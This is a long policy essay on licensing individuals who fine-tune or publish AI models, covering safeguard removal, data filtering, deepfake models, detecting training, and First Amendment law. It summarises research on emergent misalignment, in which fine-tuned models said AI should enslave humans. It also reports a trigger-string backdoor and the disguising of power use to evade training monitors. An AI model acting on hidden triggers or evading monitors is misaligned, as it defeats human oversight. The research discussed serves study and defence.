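The study has important limits. OpenAI wanted to release the model, and the results contributed to its decision to do so. The training sets were fairly small and the software tools were simple, so a better-prepared attacker might have gotten more out of the model. The researchers didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so those models' worst cases could be worse than the table shows. Most of the tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

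Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging each release only by what it adds to existing open models, because several releases could each look like a small step but together reach a dangerous level.

Worst-case testing has since been recommended more generally. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls it necessary before any open-weight release, because ordinary tests can give only a lower bound on what an altered model might do. The framework asks developers to consider the whole range of versions others might make, including merged and quantized ones.

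### How far open models trail closed ones

A hobbyist can get a more capable model by starting from a better base model than by fine-tuning an older one, so what hobbyists can build depends heavily on how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates of this gap since 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it in days for particular models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity.

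| Date of estimate | What it covers | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability, average | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China | 93 days | Raschka |
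| December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days | Raschka |

The figures come from different tests, so they don't show a clear trend. According to *How far behind are open models?*, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model.

The gap between open and closed models also depends on the task. An independent evaluation cited by Lawfare compared Kimi 2.5, an open model from January 2026, with closed models one to two months older. Kimi was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

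Even the longer gaps are short enough for a new open model to surpass what fine-tuning achieved in the gpt-oss experiment. In October 2026 the best open model for cybersecurity was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. By Barry's estimate, it matched the best closed models from March or April of that year, which came about a year after OpenAI's o3. The fine-tuned gpt-oss never reached o3's level in cybersecurity. A person who downloads GLM-5.3 and changes nothing therefore gets a model considerably better at hacking than the one OpenAI's researchers could make from gpt-oss in 2025.

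Software makers sometimes publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, and an attacker who reads the fix can work out what was wrong. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The researchers apparently ran the model without fine-tuning it.

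These results are another reason to set a hobbyist's tier by the base model, though they come mainly from one heavily trained general model. Fine-tuning probably adds more on subjects the base model had little training in, for instance because its maker deliberately left them out of the training data.

### Weakening safeguards

People can remove a model's safeguards cheaply, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that this also applies to closed models whose makers let customers fine-tune them. This complicates graded licensing. If removing safeguards took much skill or equipment, an authority could reserve some privileges for people with more of either, but a beginner can do it too.

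One way to make harmful fine-tuning harder is to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start, so that a person who gets past its refusals has little harmful information to extract. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times what earlier defenses had withstood. They did about as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on unfiltered data.

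By the usual formula, that much further training takes

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

or about a day and a half of arithmetic on a good home graphics card. This is a real improvement on safeguards that fail almost at once, but it doesn't show that the models would hold out against someone willing to spend a month. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool.

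OpenAI's experience with filtering was less encouraging. It had filtered hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and cut the data from several biology sources by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability that hadn't had the same cut. They expected gpt-oss to do worse in biology, but it did about as well. This doesn't contradict the filtering study, because OpenAI reduced the biology data rather than removing it, and the two models differed in other ways. But it suggests that a light version of the method may achieve little.

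Filtering is best suited to harms that depend on specialized knowledge. It would do much less to prevent abusive messages, because a model can write them with the ordinary language it needs to write anything.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats tamper resistance as a key research goal and says it is still unclear how to rigorously estimate an altered model's worst behavior. Current safeguards typically fail when someone tampers with the weights, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. If safeguards came to withstand tampering, license tiers could depend on how well the base model resists it, with lighter rules for people who work on models that are hard to misuse.

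### Changing behavior by accident

Hobbyists can also damage a model without meaning to. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, although the effect was smaller than with harmful data.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, on 6,000 coding examples. In each one, a user asked for help and got code with a security hole that the answer didn't mention. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers were malicious. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, or gave advice likely to injure the person asking.

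Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly across many others, an effect called "emergent misalignment." In one study, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on eight questions the researchers selected, while the original model almost never did. On a broader set of questions, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 percent.

The apparent purpose of the insecure code mattered. When the user in the training examples asked for the same code for a computer security class, the model didn't become broadly malicious. One plausible explanation is that the original examples taught the model to act like someone who deceives people, which then affected everything else it wrote.

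Turner, Soligo and colleagues got similar results later in 2025 by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips about extreme sports. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion weights.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect was broad but uneven, with some questions drawing far worse answers than others. The researchers varied the learning schedule, which controls how strongly each example changes the weights. No schedule clearly improved the model's behavior elsewhere without making it learn the narrow task less well. However, the researchers could use the model's internal calculations before fine-tuning to partly predict its behavior afterward. In principle, a tool based on this could warn hobbyists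 before they start training.

A simpler precaution is to ask the finished model some unrelated questions. If it gives a malicious answer 6 percent of the time, the chance of seeing at least one in 50 answers is

1 − 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

The check would take a hobbyist perhaps an hour, and a license exam could easily cover it. But the check wouldn't catch everything. Betley and colleagues also trained a model that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a certain string of characters, so it would have looked safe when asked ordinary questions.

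Hobbyists' data will seldom be as consistently bad as the data in these experiments, so the effect is probably weaker in everyday use. The experiments also measured what models wrote, not whether anyone was hurt. Still, an exam is better suited to reducing accidents like these than deliberate misuse.

### Harm from training image models

The clearest harm from individuals' fine-tuning is deepfakes, or realistic fake images of identifiable people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined the records of models on Hugging Face and Civitai, a popular site for sharing image generators, and identified almost 35,000 downloadable variants made to produce deepfakes. Civitai hosted most of them. Women were the targets of 96 percent, and many listings indicated that the purpose was to make sexual images without consent.

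Here the harm starts with fine-tuning, because a general image model usually can't draw a private person who wasn't in its training data. Someone has to train it on that person's face, and other people can then download the variant and run it.

Training a model to make deepfakes can take as little as 15 minutes on a consumer computer. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, that is at most about 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly a millionth of the European Union's lower threshold. It is also about a fiftieth of what the hobbyist in the earlier example would use to fine-tune a language model on 100 million tokens of text. A license based on compute would therefore put the deepfake maker in a lower tier than someone teaching a chatbot to write detective stories.

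These variants already broke the rules of the sites that hosted them, so their number is evidence of weak enforcement more than of a lack of rules.

Some people use the same kind of training to make sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, finds such material online and works to have it removed. Its analysts found 202 custom models on a single dark-web forum in December 2025, according to its *Harm without limits* (2026). Some reproduced the likenesses of known abuse victims, and others those of child actors and athletes. A model trained on a survivor's old photographs can produce new images of that person for as long as copies of the model exist.

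The Internet Watch Foundation assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, 14 percent more than the year before, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, so if the charity counted the same way in both years, still images fell by about a third. These figures cover only what analysts found, and people also share models and images over private, encrypted networks that the analysts can't see.

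Some of the people responsible for this abuse use software built by others instead of training a model themselves. The charity also describes apps that let users produce abusive images with little effort and no technical knowledge. In a Spanish case from 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 reported that someone had used such apps on pictures of them, and investigators identified 11 boys who had made or circulated the images.

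A graded license makes little sense for AI models designed to produce child sexual abuse images, since no exam could qualify a person to make them. Governments have turned to criminal law instead. As of March 2026, the British Parliament was close to making it an offense to make, adapt, possess or supply such a model. The European Union was negotiating a similar ban. No American federal law explicitly prohibited these models, although producing the images could already be a crime.

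### Harm from running models

Attackers who break into computer networks seem to have less need to train a model. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) quotes the agency saying that attackers combined hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." These resellers sell unauthorized access to models that run on a company's own computers.

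The hacking software directs the model through an attack step by step. Security professionals originally built such programs to test their clients' defenses. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina at a hacker conference. The attacker named the target and asked for a way in, and the software found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

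Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency said the attackers weren't using any new kinds of weakness. Their tools worked faster, more cheaply and searched more thoroughly than people did. They were also easy to detect, at least for now, and ordinary security measures would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

Nothing in the agency's account suggests that the attackers trained or altered a model. This fits the results from gpt-oss, where extra training in hacking added almost nothing. Companies had already trained the open models to write and test code, whereas an image model needs training on each new victim's face. A license for fine-tuning would have applied to the people who made the deepfake variants, but an attacker who only downloads and runs a model would not need one.

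## Could unlicensed training be detected?

Fine-tuning a model at home is harder to detect than a radio transmission or a rocket launch because it produces only some heat, fan noise and a slightly higher electricity bill. Files on the computer would show that the training had taken place, but an investigator would need a reason to look at them. An authority would therefore depend mostly on companies that supply something the developer needs, or on finding the finished model.

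### Power meters and chip readings

Researchers can recognize training from outside a data center by its power use. When many chips train one model together, they pause their calculations about once a second to exchange results, and their power use rises and falls with this cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham show in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) that a meter on the building's supply could pick up the pattern.

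The method caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of power readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The best of eight tested ways to disguise the rhythm of power use hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute samples, but the method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs from a full day of readings. In small experiments, an operator using that disguise also needed roughly two to four times as much compute to get an equally good model. All the power readings were simulated, so the method may do worse at a real site.

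It would probably do much worse in a home. A single graphics card has no other chips to wait for, so its power use may not show the same rhythm. The 13-hour fine-tuning job described earlier would draw about 600 watts, much like a demanding video game on the same card. Training a deepfake model can take 15 minutes, which at that rate would use about as much electricity as boiling a full kettle.

The graphics card's own sensors provide more evidence of training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of Nvidia chips, including three found in home computers. Some runs trained models, some only used them, and others did unrelated work such as mining cryptocurrency. A program using readings such as temperature and memory use distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy, but its accuracy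 fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised cases.

Rahman and Tajdari note that proposals for monitoring AI generally leave out consumer hardware. They tested consumer hardware only to see how well their method carried over to it. The method also needs readings that the computer's owner can't alter, which would be hard to guarantee on a machine the owner fully controls.

Even a tamper-proof version would produce mostly false alarms in homes. The program wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the runs that weren't training. Suppose an authority monitored a million gaming computers, and 1,000 of them were training a model. The program would flag about 989 of those and about 30,600 others, so only 3 percent of its alarms would be correct. Its alarms also wouldn't show whether the 989 people had licenses or what their models were for.

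### Where a rule could take hold

If hardware dealers had to ask for a license, they might notice someone buying forty powerful graphics cards. They would miss everyone who already owned a card or bought one secondhand. Most buyers want the cards for games, so the check would inconvenience many people who never train a model. Dealers would also check each buyer much less often than sellers of rocket motors do, because a flier uses up propellant on every flight while a card lasts for years. American export rules restrict shipments of the most powerful chips to some countries, but no law seems to require shops to ask domestic customers for a license.

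Companies that rent out computers are better placed, since they know who is paying and can measure use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that they add up each customer's compute and report it twice a year to the Commerce Department or to accredited auditors. The total would be

compute = peak speed × utilization × active seconds × number of chips.

Suppose a hobbyist rents one data-center chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and keeps it 40 percent busy for 12,000 seconds, or 3 hours and 20 minutes. The report would show 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same as the 13-hour job at home. It would show the same number if the hobbyist had been running a chatbot or simulating the weather. Such reports could identify people who use enormous amounts of compute, but they would not show who is fine-tuning.

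A customer could also divide the work among several providers, so the proposal says providers would probably have to share information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a stricter version in which providers would verify who a customer is, who owns the customer's company and what the computing is for. In a milder version, providers would count chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Almost no hobbyist would trigger those warnings.

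The United States doesn't seem to have a general duty of this kind. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud providers verify foreign customers' identities, but it doesn't appear to have issued a final rule. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an objection that identity checks would conflict with other rules, such as privacy law. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, thought work on the checks was moving too slowly.

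Providers would need time to prepare for license checks. Anthropic switched off its Mythos and Fable models in June 2026 because it couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). A sudden order to check every customer's AI license could similarly lead providers to switch off services.

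Payment services could help find people who rent computers or sell access to a harmful model. They can also put pressure on a website. In May 2025 Civitai, the image-model site that hosted most of the deepfake variants described earlier, banned models of real people, citing its payment processors and new laws. But someone who downloads a free model and alters it at home makes no payment for a bank to notice. American banks must identify their customers and report suspicious transactions under laws against money laundering, but those laws don't require them to check whether a customer is training AI.

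Model repositories could require a license number with every upload and remove models that lacked one. This would cover most of the models that strangers can easily find, but not those that people keep private or send directly to friends. The repositories would have to check for compliance, since their existing rules didn't keep out the deepfake variants. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to deal with reports of illegal content, but not to confirm that an uploader is qualified to train a model.

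A law could instead put the duty on the person who publishes the model. The published model would then be evidence, although an authority would still have to connect an account name to a real person. California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, comes fairly close. It requires developers to post a summary of the training data for generative AI that they offer to Californians, even if it is free. The law counts some fine-tuning as development, so it may already apply to some hobbyists.

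### How well people keep the duties they already have

People who share models often have to follow the copyright terms of whatever they built on. Some terms forbid commercial use, and others require anyone who adapts the work to share it on the same terms. Almost nobody checks whether people comply, so how often adapted models keep the original terms gives a rough idea of how people treat an unchecked duty.

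In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model trained on it to an application that used the model. The chains contained 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications. In 91,067 chains (39 percent), an item with no declared terms was followed later by one with definite terms. One popular language model, used by at least 1,656 applications, carries a permissive label although nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no stated terms.

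Restrictions rarely lasted to the end of a chain from dataset to application. Permissive terms survived 95.1 percent of the time, but each category that imposed real obligations survived less than 7 percent of the time. Of the 15,678 chains that began with a dataset under share-alike terms, only 739 ended with an application under the same kind of terms. StarCoder, a model that writes code, comes with terms specific to AI models. Of the 321 applications that used it and declared their own terms, 314 had dropped terms of that kind.

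These figures overstate how many people broke a legal duty. The researchers compared labels, not full legal texts, and an application's author can choose permissive terms for their own code while still obeying the model's terms. The sample also favored popular models and included only those that declared their training data in a standard field, which 7.1 percent of models on Hugging Face do. It doesn't separate hobbyists from companies.

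People do better when a website asks for something directly. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026.

| What the developer provided | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| Explicit copyright terms | 425 | 85.0% |
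| Safety information | 376 | 75.2% |
| A policy on acceptable use | 106 | 21.2% |

Across the whole site, about a third of models have no card, so the most popular ones are far better documented than the rest. Within the top 500, though, models with more downloads didn't tend to have fuller safety information. The last row doesn't count Alibaba's Qwen models, because their cards and copyright terms don't mention the use policy Alibaba has for them. Including them would nearly double the share, to about 40 percent.

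The researchers measured safety information largely by searching for keywords, so a model card could score well without containing anything useful. They found that many cards had only vague warnings and no description of how the model was tested. They also note that companies often have no practical way to see what others do with their open models.

If repositories asked for a license number, most uploaders would probably enter one, but the site would have to check the numbers against the authority's records to make sure they were genuine. That check would be easy to automate and much more reliable than asking people to pass on restrictions themselves.

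### Ways around a threshold

Some developers could stay within the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes how companies might do this under the EU's AI Act. A company could build a smaller model that performs as well as a larger one, or use a large model to teach a small one that falls below the compute threshold. It could also spread training over many devices, which would make the total compute hard to measure and give it an excuse for not knowing it had crossed the threshold.

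A company could also move its servers abroad, but the Act covers foreign suppliers when people in the EU use what their systems produce. Courts may also reject the argument that a law doesn't apply because the servers are elsewhere. Google once made that argument about an Illinois privacy law, but a judge let the case continue because Illinois residents had taken and uploaded the photographs in the state.

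Yew and colleagues found little evidence that companies were already avoiding the Act, which was still new, and they relied mostly on examples from other industries. Hobbyists have even less reason to avoid it, because their own training falls far below its thresholds. They would have more reason to avoid an individual license that set much lower thresholds or applied to everyone who altered a capable model.

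An individual could upload a model to a foreign site in minutes. The requirement to hold a personal license would still apply to a developer who lived in the country, but the authority would have difficulty proving who had uploaded the model. The site's operator might refuse to identify the uploader.

### Training over the internet

Until recently, training a large model across ordinary internet connections was impractical because the chips had to exchange so much data. Newer methods let each computer work alone for longer and then send a compressed summary of its changes to the model, so strangers can pool their machines. Kryś and colleagues distinguish such pooling from a company linking its own data centers, because a volunteer network could eventually have nobody in charge whom a government could order to stop.

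Four projects show how far decentralized training had come by mid-2026. The figures come from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) and *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (Epoch AI, 2025). The compute totals for Consilience and Covenant-72B are estimates from the usual formula.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Compute | Who could take part |
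|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Approved participants |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Anyone with about eight top data-center chips |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² FLOP | Anyone with a suitable graphics card, 60 at a time |

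Training Covenant-72B took nearly five times the compute at which the EU's duties for general-purpose models normally begin. At least 70 participants contributed, and the resulting model performed about as well as one of similar size that Meta released in 2023. But few individuals own eight chips of the kind it required.

Pluralis-8B was trained on equipment closer to what hobbyists own. Over 40 days in May and June 2026, outsiders contributed 330 machines, 55 percent of which used one of two models of gaming card. But the typical machine had about 500 gigabytes of main memory, far more than a gaming computer has, so many contributors were probably using rented or professional equipment. Pluralis Research, the company behind the project, also supplied 44 of the roughly 100 machines running at any one time.

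An authority could have found this project easily. A central program run by Pluralis admitted each machine, recorded its owner's account and could block the machine later. A public website showed how many machines were taking part and where they were. A lone hobbyist fine-tuning a model is much harder to detect than a group that has to recruit strangers.

Regulators would also have to decide whether each contributor counts as a developer. Each contributed machine did less than 10²⁰ FLOP on average, and no contributor ever held the complete model. Licensing the organizer would be simpler if the project had one.

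In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized projects used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models. The decentralized projects' compute had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold at the frontier. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five years. Epoch AI doubts that volunteers can gather enough chips to close it before 2030.

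Decentralized projects could cross legal thresholds long before they caught up. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. A network that sustained this speed for 100 days would perform

2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

about twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. AI training would use the machines less efficiently, so the real total would be lower. Epoch AI concludes that rules enforced only through large data centers will miss models up to whatever size these networks can train.

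### The case for controlling hosts and companies

A government may be able to prevent much harm without knowing what people do at home. Khawam accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still work if applied at the right chokepoints. The same reasoning could apply to domestic rules for the companies that hobbyists depend on.

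Downloads are concentrated enough to make review practical. About 44,000 models, or 1.5 percent of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly all its downloads. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 7,400 hours, or a year's work for four people. The site could review each model once its downloads passed a set number.

Kryś and colleagues point out that not everyone who can download a model's weights can run it for thousands of users, because that usually takes expensive chips in data centers. A cloud provider could cut off a customer who was using an altered model for mass fraud, even if the customer had trained it at home.

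Companies are also worth suing. Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, circulated among AI developers under a permissive label until a Danish rights group had it taken down in 2023. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. Copies of Books3 may well survive on private computers, but the settlement gives any company with money a strong reason to check where its data came from.

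Controls on companies would do little to stop someone who privately trained a model to make sexual images of a classmate, or who ran an altered model on a gaming graphics card to break into one company's network. The police would usually learn of such cases from the victim. If they found the training files on a seized computer, prosecutors could add a charge of unlicensed training, but in many places they could already prosecute the person for the harm itself.

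## Would a license to train or publish models be lawful, and what would it cost?

The American government could probably require a license to publish the most dangerous AI models, but courts might strike down a license that covered every hobbyist. The First Amendment protects speech, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether a model's weights are speech.

The limits on Congress's power over private computers are a smaller obstacle. In 2005 the Supreme Court let Congress ban marijuana that people grew at home for their own use, because homegrown crops taken together affected a national market. Fine-tuning usually starts with a model downloaded from another state or country, so the case for federal power should be at least as strong.

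### Why courts distrust prior approval

A government that punishes speech afterward has to prove its case in court, but one that requires approval first can stop the speech by refusing permission or not answering. American judges call such a requirement a prior restraint and presume that it is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

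Even a permit that anyone can get may be unlawful. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio village's rule that people needed a permit to go door to door promoting a cause. The permit was free and the village gave it to anyone who filled out a form, but applicants lost their anonymity and couldn't canvass spontaneously. If models are speech, a free and automatic license to publish them could be struck down for similar reasons.

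The main case on how a licensing system must work is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that the censors would have approved it, but the Court overturned his conviction because the approval process was unfair. It required the following safeguards:

- The censor must approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed time.
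- The censor has to prove that the film is unprotected. The exhibitor doesn't have to prove the opposite.
- The court must rule promptly.

The Court has been less strict about permits that don't depend on what people say. In a 2002 case about permits for large events in Chicago's parks, it required clear standards and access to a court but not the full *Freedman* procedure. An exam for AI developers would resemble the park permit if the authority tested only what applicants knew and licensed everyone who passed. If officials instead read a model's answers before deciding whether to allow its release, the system would be much closer to film censorship.

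Secret criteria would be hard to defend under either approach. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the Trump administration's unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models as a de facto licensing system. Companies may accept the secrecy to stay on good terms with the government, but a hobbyist couldn't prepare for a review without knowing the criteria.

### From encryption to printed guns

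In the 1990s, American export rules treated strong encryption software much like a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and needed the State Department's permission to share it. He first asked in 1992, and the department refused permission for both the program and his paper about it (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*).

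Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled for him. It agreed that his source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was speech, because cryptographers use code to explain ideas to each other as mathematicians use equations. The court declined to decide whether object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, was speech too. It also found that the export rules gave officials too much discretion and lacked safeguards like those in *Freedman*.

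The court then withdrew this opinion so that a larger group of judges could hear the case, but the government settled first. The best-known ruling that "code is speech" therefore has no legal force, although other courts have often cited it.

Peter Junger, a law professor, had a similar dispute over encryption code he wanted to post on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

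That second point has often helped the government. In 2001 another appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but still upheld an order against distributing it. A year earlier, the same court had upheld a registration requirement for a company whose software told customers when to trade currency futures. The judges didn't regard the software's instructions as protected speech because customers were supposed to follow them without thinking.

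The most relevant recent case concerns files for 3D-printed guns. A 2018 New Jersey law makes it a crime to give such files to people who aren't licensed gun manufacturers, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026). A similar AI law might let developers share certain model weights only with license holders.

The company Defense Distributed challenged the New Jersey law and lost in the Third Circuit in February 2026. Judge Krause (2026), who wrote the opinion, acknowledged that the case "treads fresh ground." The court held that the First Amendment covers some code but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use," as quoted by the gun-rights site Bearing Arms (2026). According to the gun-control group Everytown Law, the person claiming protection must show that the code is expressive.

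The court refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to hear it, arguing that appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code.

### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks publishing weights is generally not speech, because weights are instructions for a machine and even an expert can't read ideas in them. He borrows an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to teach them how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) likewise conclude in *Securing the Weights* that sharing weights is conduct.

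Rozenshtein allows some exceptions. A restriction on sharing weights could violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model, much as a ban on selling a video game would. He considers this a minor problem because most people use AI through a company's website. Hobbyists need the weights themselves, so they have a better claim to this exception than most users.

Rozenshtein and two coauthors also argue in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that safety rules should usually survive First Amendment challenges even if model weights are partly expressive. They say courts should apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires a rule to serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and to restrict speech no more than that purpose requires. They compare such rules to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which also stops protesters from burning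 effigies but isn't aimed at their message.

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, takes the opposite view. He argues that a language model's weights are data representing a body of human writing that people chose, not instructions. In 2024 the Supreme Court said that a curated collection of other people's speech can be protected expression, even when software does much of the curating. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC transcripts, and Paradis thinks this shows that weights carry a point of view.

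Paradis does not think it matters that nobody can read the weights directly, since nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either. He would therefore apply strict scrutiny to laws on the size, development or distribution of language models. The government would have to show that the law was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which it seldom does. Paradis excludes models of things like protein folding, so a license for models trained on virus genomes might face an easier test.

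His argument is stronger for some hobbyists than for the companies he seems to have in mind. Someone who picks 3,000 letters to teach a model one author's style makes choices much as an editor does, while someone who only quantizes a model does not. Courts could protect the first person's file but not the second's, which would make licensing awkward because a license has to apply before anyone has examined either file.

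Other writers focus on how people use models. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, so the First Amendment protects a model's output. EFF, the digital rights group that represented Bernstein, says the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models raise the same concerns as the old controls on encryption. It considers export controls especially easy to abuse when the government imposes them without clear standards.

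No court seems to have decided whether training a model is speech. A law can restrict speech by burdening the steps needed to produce it, so a training license could do so even though training is, on its face, arithmetic on a private machine. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink because it singled out newspapers. Requiring a license to train a model that writes political satire looks more like that tax, while requiring one to train models on pathogen data looks like a safety rule.

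A legislature could lower the risk by regulating only weights. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) point out that AI has many components, and that opening each one serves some goals and undermines others. Without a license, people could still publish research papers and training code, which have the strongest claim to be speech.

### Could a careful license survive?

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) argues that the First Amendment doesn't rule out licensing, even if it protects models to some degree. MIRI, which published the paper, calls it a starting point. Mark expects that tests for bioweapon instructions would examine the content of a model's output, so courts might apply strict scrutiny, but he thinks the government could still win. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, and didn't require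 proof that an attack was imminent.

That precedent helps justify licensing models that could plausibly aid a mass killing, but it does little to justify requiring a license to alter a small chatbot. A license requirement for all fine-tuning would probably fail strict scrutiny, because most fine-tuning is harmless and the government can pass narrower laws, such as a ban on models built to make images of child abuse. A requirement that covered only the publication of highly capable models might survive intermediate scrutiny.

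In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, even though nobody knows how courts will rule. This seems sensible, since hobbyists would want clear criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal even if the Constitution didn't require them. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) is less hopeful and sees only a narrow path to federal regulation of open weights.

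### Why radio licenses survived

Amateur radio operators also use their equipment to speak, yet they need a license. The Supreme Court accepted radio licensing in 1943 because stations interfere with each other and the airwaves don't have room for everyone. In 1969 it relied on the same scarcity to uphold a rule requiring broadcasters to give people airtime to answer personal attacks.

The Court declined to apply this reasoning to cable television in 1994 or to the internet in 1997. It fits home computing no better, because one person training a model doesn't stop a neighbor from training another. Powerful chips are in short supply, but buyers compete for them on price rather than getting them from the government.

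A license for AI developers would have to be justified by danger instead, as licenses for pilots and explosives dealers are. Courts generally accept danger as a reason to regulate conduct, but they may ask for evidence. ATF lost to the rocketry clubs because it couldn't support its classification of their propellant with measurements. That case didn't involve speech, and a court applying the First Amendment would probably expect at least as much evidence.

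### State laws and Europe

Montana gives its residents some protection whether or not computing is speech. Its Right to Compute Act of 2025 allows the government to restrict privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test close to strict scrutiny. Under the act, protecting people from harmful deepfakes is a compelling interest. New Hampshire legislators have proposed adding a right to compute to their state constitution.

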